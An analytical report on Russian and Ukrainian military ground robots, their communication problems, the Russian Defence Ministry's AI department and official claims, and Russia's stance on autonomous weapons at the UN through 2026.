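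Ground robots can lose their signal even when nobody is jamming it. The obstacles that weaken a low-flying drone's link have a greater effect on an antenna a metre above the ground, which can easily end up in radio shadow, where the signal doesn't reach. Over flat, empty ground, the curve of the Earth would limit the link between a robot's antenna at 1 m and an operator's at 2 m to about 10 km. A relay drone hovering at 100 m would raise the limit to about 45 km. In practice, the ranges are shorter. The Ukrainian research group StateWatch (2026), in *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси (НРК) у війні Росії проти України*, gives 3 to 10 km for the Kurier ("Courier"), now Russia's most common ground robot, and 4 km for a similar model called Varan.

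Stopping is the simplest response, requiring only a timer that cuts the motors when no command arrives, but it leaves the robot stranded, perhaps in full view of enemy drones. Returning is harder because the robot has to determine its position. If satellite navigation works, it can retrace its recorded path, which is automation. If jamming has also disrupted satellite navigation, or a shell has cratered the road since the robot passed, it needs cameras or other sensors to find a way back. Continuing the mission is harder still because the robot has to drive over ground it has not covered before. None of these responses requires the robot to choose a target, and an armed robot could hold its fire until the link returned.

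Russian engineers had known about the problem for years. During trials in Syria, the Uran-9, a large combat robot, lost contact with its operator 19 times, according to StateWatch. Its gun also fired with a delay and could not fire on the move. By 2026 at least one production robot, the Impuls-M, had a navigation system that could bring it back to base after it lost contact. In March of that year a Moscow military academy patented a robot with a neural network that could do the same. As described, both systems meet the soldiers' request, but StateWatch gives no combat results for either.

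Designers can also try to keep the link open. Some Russian robots use fibre-optic cable, which can snag or break on the ground, and others use relays or mesh radio, in which each set passes on the others' signals. According to internal Russian army documents cited by StateWatch, the American satellite internet service Starlink provided stable control. Russian troops lost access to it in February 2026. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, considered this a serious blow but argued that Starlink could be replaced. The immediate effect on ground robots was apparently severe. According to Ukrainian military reporting in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*, infantry had to control them from nearby with hand-held consoles, which again exposed the operators to the danger that the robots were supposed to spare them.

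### Ground robots at the front by 2026

Few of the robots that Russia promoted before and during the two forums reached the fighting. By May 2024, Bendett had found no sign of the Uran-9 or several other prewar combat robots at the front. A volunteer organisation took the Marker to Donbas in early 2023, with no visible results. According to StateWatch, Dmitry Rogozin, who had promoted the robot, said in December 2024 that the military customer had lost interest at the demonstration stage.

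Russian troops instead adopted small, cheap tracked vehicles, many from volunteers. The basic Kurier cost about a million roubles ($11,000) and could carry up to 200 kg of supplies, a wounded soldier or a machine gun. In April 2024 a Russian soldier described several Kuriers surprising Ukrainian defenders and causing casualties. Bendett thought this might be the assault that a Ukrainian drone unit had filmed in March, in which FPV drones destroyed the robots. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said troops had received several hundred ground robots in 2024 and would get about ten times as many in 2025. StateWatch found at least 20 types in combat by April 2026, all still remotely controlled.

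In 2026, the Russian drone developer Alexey Chadaev said that Russia was scaling back its use of ground robots while Ukraine was using more. He said that thousands of Russia's robots were in storage and many had been lost in radio shadow.

Chadaev was right about Ukraine. Its ground robots carried out just over 7,500 missions in January 2026 and more than 31,000 in October, according to Ukrainian defence ministry figures in Charter97's *Украина в четыре раза увеличила число миссий наземных роботов на фронте* (2026). Most delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded. The Insider gives 22,000 for the first quarter, so nearly all the growth came after March. By August the monthly figure had passed 25,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Since September 2025, Ukrainian units have been able to earn points for documented robot deliveries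 and spend them on new robots. This encourages them to record every trip, so the real growth may be somewhat smaller. Still, Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that robots did 80 per cent of the supply work in one Ukrainian brigade and 90 per cent around Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad.

The evidence for a Russian retreat from ground robots is mixed. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 by mid-September, including more than 500 in August. By late November the claimed total had passed 4,000. If these figures are even roughly right, Russia was still sending hundreds of robots a month to the front. But *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports that the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally was only 3,213 for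 the whole war. Drone crews may have counted damaged robots, or hit the same one twice. Ukraine also said the losses were forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs, which fits Chadaev's account better.

His figure for robots in storage is plausible if Belousov's plan for 2025 succeeded, but StateWatch estimated Russian production at only hundreds a year. The army has not given up on the machines. Paratroopers dropped a Kurier from a transport aircraft in exercises in autumn 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Paratroopers Airdrop Kurier UGV from an Il-76 for the First Time* (2026).

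Radio shadow is a convincing explanation for some of the losses, and StateWatch also considered the control link the robots' most critical weakness, though mainly because of jamming. Neither source breaks down the losses by cause. Hills and ruins block Ukrainian signals too, so terrain alone cannot explain why the two armies took opposite approaches. Ukraine's continued access to Starlink probably explains part of the difference.

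Ukraine has also begun to test robots that rely less on the link. In late 2026 its 429th Achilles brigade and the manufacturer Tencore tested an AI navigation system on a ground robot in combat, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* reported that the robot covered nearly 20 km autonomously. The system drove the vehicle but did not choose targets.

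## The Defence Ministry's AI department and what officials said about autonomy

On 17 August 2022, the third day of Army-2022, Alexander Osadchuk, head of the Defence Ministry's Main Directorate of Innovative Development, announced that the ministry had created a department for artificial intelligence. He said the department would "intensify work" on AI for weapons, according to Buchaniec (2022).

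The plan dated from at least May 2021, when Mikhail Osyko, a member of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, said the department would have its own budget and be ready by 1 December, TASS reported. Sources disagree about whether the ministry met that date. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) still lists the department as a work in progress, while *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023) gives 2021 as the year of its creation. The ministry probably decided to create the department in 2021 and announced its creation at the forum.

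### One department for scattered research

The ministry wanted to manage its AI research better. Its own departments, research institutes and arms manufacturers all had AI projects, and Bendett and Edmonds expected most of them to report to the new department. By 2022 more than 150 enterprises and research bodies were working on AI for weapons and combat, according to figures from the ministry's media group that Zysk cites. The ministry's Era technology park had run an AI laboratory since 2019. According to Zysk, the ministry lacked enough influence over the practical use of the research.

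Vasily Yelistratov, the department's head, planned a database of useful technologies. His staff would assess them and recommend some to the defence industry, and projects that passed would go to Era for testing. Little is publicly known about how many have gone there.

Information about spending is also scarce. In 2020 the ministry ordered a military AI system for 387.8 million roubles (about $5 million), due in November 2022, according to Colonel E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer whose article CNA translated. Glukhov also lists the ministry's planned spending on AI research for 2020, 2021 and 2022, but the three sums add up to almost exactly the contract price, so they are probably the same money. He puts American military investment in AI at $2.5 billion for 2021 alone. Secret programmes and AI work within weapons contracts would raise the Russian total, but outsiders cannot tell by how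 much.

On the same day as Osadchuk's announcement, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told the forum that a National Centre for AI Development would open in September. This was a civilian body attached to the government. Its job was to find AI products that businesses, scientists and state agencies could use, according to TASS's *Center for AI development affiliated to Russian government to be launched* (2022). His examples of success came from finance, health care and social services. But the idea for the centre came out of a 2018 conference that the Defence Ministry helped to run and that also recommended the laboratory at Era.

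### What Yelistratov meant by artificial intelligence

In an interview at Army-2022, Yelistratov told TASS that AI was "present in all weapons", especially high-precision ones (TASS, *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army*, 2022). This is literally false, since a rifle or a towed howitzer contains no AI. Whether even guided missiles contain AI depends on how one defines it.

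Russia's 2019 national AI strategy defines AI as technology that imitates human thinking, including the ability to learn and to find solutions without a predetermined algorithm. Glukhov similarly warns against confusing AI with automated systems that follow a fixed program. But a Russian military dictionary that Zysk quotes defines AI much more loosely, to include devices that replace human mental work and provide the basis for automated control. By that standard, even the P-700 Granit, a Soviet anti-ship missile, could count as AI. Russian military writers often use "intellectualisation" for newer technology that learns, to distinguish it from automation. Yelistratov used this word, but he could have meant either, since Nadibaidze found that the literature also uses it as another name for automation.

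Yelistratov gave more specific examples at Army-2024. He said many armoured vehicles came back from repair with "AI elements", which www1.ru's *Ministry of Defense* (2024) lists as remotely controlled weapon mounts, automatic target tracking and movement support systems. A remotely controlled weapon mount doesn't need AI. Target tracking may use image recognition, as the Lancet appears to do, but simpler software can also follow a moving shape. Yelistratov said the upgraded vehicles achieved "completely different results", but the ministry published none of these results, so the claim is hard to check.

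Loose definitions also make official targets hard to assess. In 2014 the ministry set a goal that 30 per cent of combat power should be robotised, or partly or fully autonomous, by 2025. The army may well have met that goal if every remotely controlled drone counts, but it fell far short if only machines that choose their own actions do.

Yelistratov also predicted in 2022 that the war of the future would be "a war of machines", and that more intelligent weapons would mean fewer losses. Much of that reduction would come from taking crews out of vehicles, which remote control can do without AI. Autonomy would save more lives only where it let operators stay farther away or let machines finish jobs that soldiers would otherwise have to do. The ministry has not published a comparison of losses in similar units with and without such equipment, which would be needed to test his claim.

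He cautioned that all this was "a matter of the future" and that soldiers' training still mattered in "the transition period". This fairly described the army's position. A year later Osadchuk praised the growth of training centres for drone pilots, who would have little to do in a war fought entirely by machines.

In another interview, TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022), Yelistratov said that information from troops in Ukraine was helping to make weapons "more efficient and smarter", but he gave no example. Several of the 2022 exhibits were direct responses to the fighting, which supports his general point, but a replacement for a Chinese camera drone does not show that the AI department improved any weapons.

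### Claims to lead the world

Putin said when he opened Army-2022 that many of Russia's new precision weapons, robots and systems based on "new physical principles" were "years, and maybe even decades, ahead" of foreign ones, TASS (2022) reported. Systems based on "new physical principles" include directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Putin also called the exhibits and demonstrations clear evidence of Russian superiority.

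The evidence is mostly against Putin's claim about robots. The national AI strategy, which he had signed, acknowledged that Russia was behind the United States and China in AI. Russian inventors held only about 2 per cent of the world's robotics patents from 2005 to 2019, although their share in military robotics was 17 per cent, according to figures in Nadibaidze. The military share is respectable, but a patent does not show that a design works in battle. The Uran-9's failures in Syria and the Chinese robot dog at the forum Putin was opening also count against his claim. His claim about precision weapons is harder to judge because doing so would require comparing the accuracy and failure rates of particular missiles.

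In TASS's *Artificial intelligence technologies prevail on Army 2023 agenda* (2023), Osadchuk said that AI was at the centre of that year's conference programme, with special attention to drones. He called drones a "booming sector" and said that troops in Ukraine were successfully using many products that firms and research bodies had developed on their own initiative. This claim is plausible, given the start-ups and volunteer projects at the 2023 forum, but a little awkward for a ministry that had just set up a department to direct such work. Zysk considers Russia's state-led, top-down model of military innovation inefficient, and some of the useful drones seem to have come from outside it.

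Shoigu, who had disparaged Western equipment at the opening ceremony, also said that Russia's high-tech weapons, including robots and drones with AI, were superior to those of NATO countries, according to Atalayar. By Army-2024 the claim was narrower. Yelistratov said only that Russia was ahead of the West in introducing AI "in some areas", which he did not name, so nobody could check the claim. He also said that sanctions had failed to influence Russia's technological development. Investigators kept finding American computers in Russian drones, which suggests that sanctions had failed to cut off supplies, but also that Russia had not replaced those computers.

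Researchers have several explanations for why Russian leaders talk about military AI so much. Zysk emphasises their wish to close the gap with the United States and NATO. Russian leaders accept that matching their opponents weapon for weapon would take a long time, so they hope for a technology that brings an advantage sooner, and they fear that their opponents will get it first. This explains the investment but not the boasts of being decades ahead, which imply that there is no gap to close.

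Nadibaidze's explanation, that Russia wants to be seen as a great power, fits the officials' boasts better. Russian leaders treat AI as a successor to spaceflight and nuclear weapons, which made other powers take the country seriously. In 2021 the Marker combat robot appeared on a postage stamp. Officials at an arms fair also have a commercial reason to praise the weapons on display.

There were also practical motives. Nadibaidze noted that before the full-scale invasion, Russian planners already saw robots as a way to cope with a shrinking number of military personnel and to keep soldiers away from the front line. The war added heavy losses and constant jamming. The equipment that Russian troops later used in quantity fits this practical explanation best. Terminal guidance spread as an answer to jamming, while the Marker, despite its prestige, was not widely adopted. In February 2025 Denis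 Manturov, by then first deputy prime minister, also described AI in practical terms, saying that the military was already using neural networks to process data and for "the prompt destruction of the target", according to TASS's *AI already being integrated into Russian equipment* (2025).

### Who decides to fire

Manturov did not explain what part a person would play in that destruction. Osadchuk had addressed the question on 18 August 2023, during Army-2023, in an interview with the ministry's Zvezda television channel. He said that AI would never have the right to use weapons, because that decision would always belong to humans, TASS reported. He also said that AI could identify things and advise on decisions, and that neural networks had proved good at navigation.

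This promise is clear, but it does not specify who must authorise a strike or when. An operator who sends a drone to search an area for tanks has decided to use force, yet the drone selects the tank. Zala had claimed a month earlier that the Lancet had worked this way. Osadchuk could have accepted such an attack as a human decision or condemned it as a machine's. Yelistratov's 2022 forum interviews do not mention authorisation.

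In the same month as Army-2022, Glukhov wrote in the military journal *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought") that neither Russian nor international law required a person to take part when a robot carried out a lethal action. He wanted a list of decisions that only people may make, and rules for when a machine must stop, such as when the enemy raises a white flag. He also warned against reducing the operator to someone who presses whatever button the AI recommends.

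Glukhov also argued that without special rules to break, nobody could be liable. This doesn't hold for deliberate attacks on civilians, which are crimes whatever the weapon, but liability is a real problem when a machine makes a mistake. In July 2022 the armed forces adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI. It may contain such rules, but it appears to be classified.

The forum's yearly congress, "Strategic Leadership and Artificial Intelligence Technologies", was a natural place for this debate. Its motto in 2022 was "National consolidation in the name of creation!" According to Aviation & Defence Universe (2022), the organisers argued that sanctions forced Russia to use domestic software, hardware and training data. The announced speakers included the health and science ministers and a first deputy defence minister.

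At the 2023 congress, participants worried about keeping IT specialists in the country. In a 2021 survey, 53 per cent of Russian IT students had said they wanted to leave. On the day of Osadchuk's interview, a session discussed a planned federal law on AI. The speakers included the head of the civilian National AI Centre, a senator and a manager from Sberbank, the largest state-owned bank. An account by an information-society institute whose chairman took part in the congress describes a discussion about balancing the interests of government, business and citizens, and does not mention weapons (IIS, 2023).

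### Russia's position at the United Nations

Russian diplomats have been more specific than the officials at the forum. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts holds the talks and decides by consensus, so any member state can block an agreement.

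In a 2021 paper, Russia committed itself to human control over autonomous weapons, however "advanced". In 2024 it told the UN that the official who assigns such a weapon's mission and orders its use is responsible for that use. But it insisted that each state should choose its own form of control, which need not be direct. The acceptable methods included limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. They also included reliability, testing and quality control in the factory. These are useful precautions, but they are not control in the usual sense, because they don't help anyone stop a well-made drone that selects the wrong target.

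The definition in the 2024 paper is also very narrow, covering only "fully autonomous" machines that work without any operator involvement and excluding "ordnance", or munitions. A state could argue that a single-use drone such as the Lancet is a munition and so falls outside the definition, even if it picks its own targets. At home, according to Nadibaidze, the Defence Ministry has used a working definition of autonomous weapons that includes remote-controlled machines. In 2021 Shoigu announced that Russia had begun producing robots that could fight autonomously, while its diplomats maintained that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

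In 2025 Russia applied the same approach to all weapons with AI, without the earlier exclusion for munitions. It rejected "meaningful human control", which many other states want as a standard, as political and unrelated to law. But it said that a person or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. The Molniya drones tested over Zaporizhzhia apparently had limits on the area and the types of target. But if they really had no antenna, nobody could have switched them off after launch, so they did not meet Russia's own standard.

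Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could protect civilians, because a machine aims more accurately and does not suffer from stress. Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) compares this claim with the record in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, more than double the previous year's casualties. Many of these drones had human pilots, so the figures don't show whether software would make more mistakes. But greater accuracy protects civilians only if the army is trying to spare them, and some pilots hunted civilians with drones steered through fibre-optic cables, which gave them a clear picture and full control.

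Russia has consistently opposed new rules on autonomous weapons. It voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on them in 2023 and 2024, arguing that existing law was sufficient and that talks in New York would undermine the expert group in Geneva, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). Zysk suggests another motive, that restrictions could slow Russian AI development and leave the country further behind.

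But Russia has also obstructed the talks in Geneva. In November 2024 it refused to accept the rules of procedure for the convention's annual meeting unless the other states restricted observers, which forced the meeting to proceed informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). A dispute over observers' rights also disrupted the opening of the convention's review conference on 16 November 2026, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

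The conference ended five days later without starting treaty negotiations. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Løvold also holds the United States responsible. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Because this requires consensus, Russia can block the instrument too.
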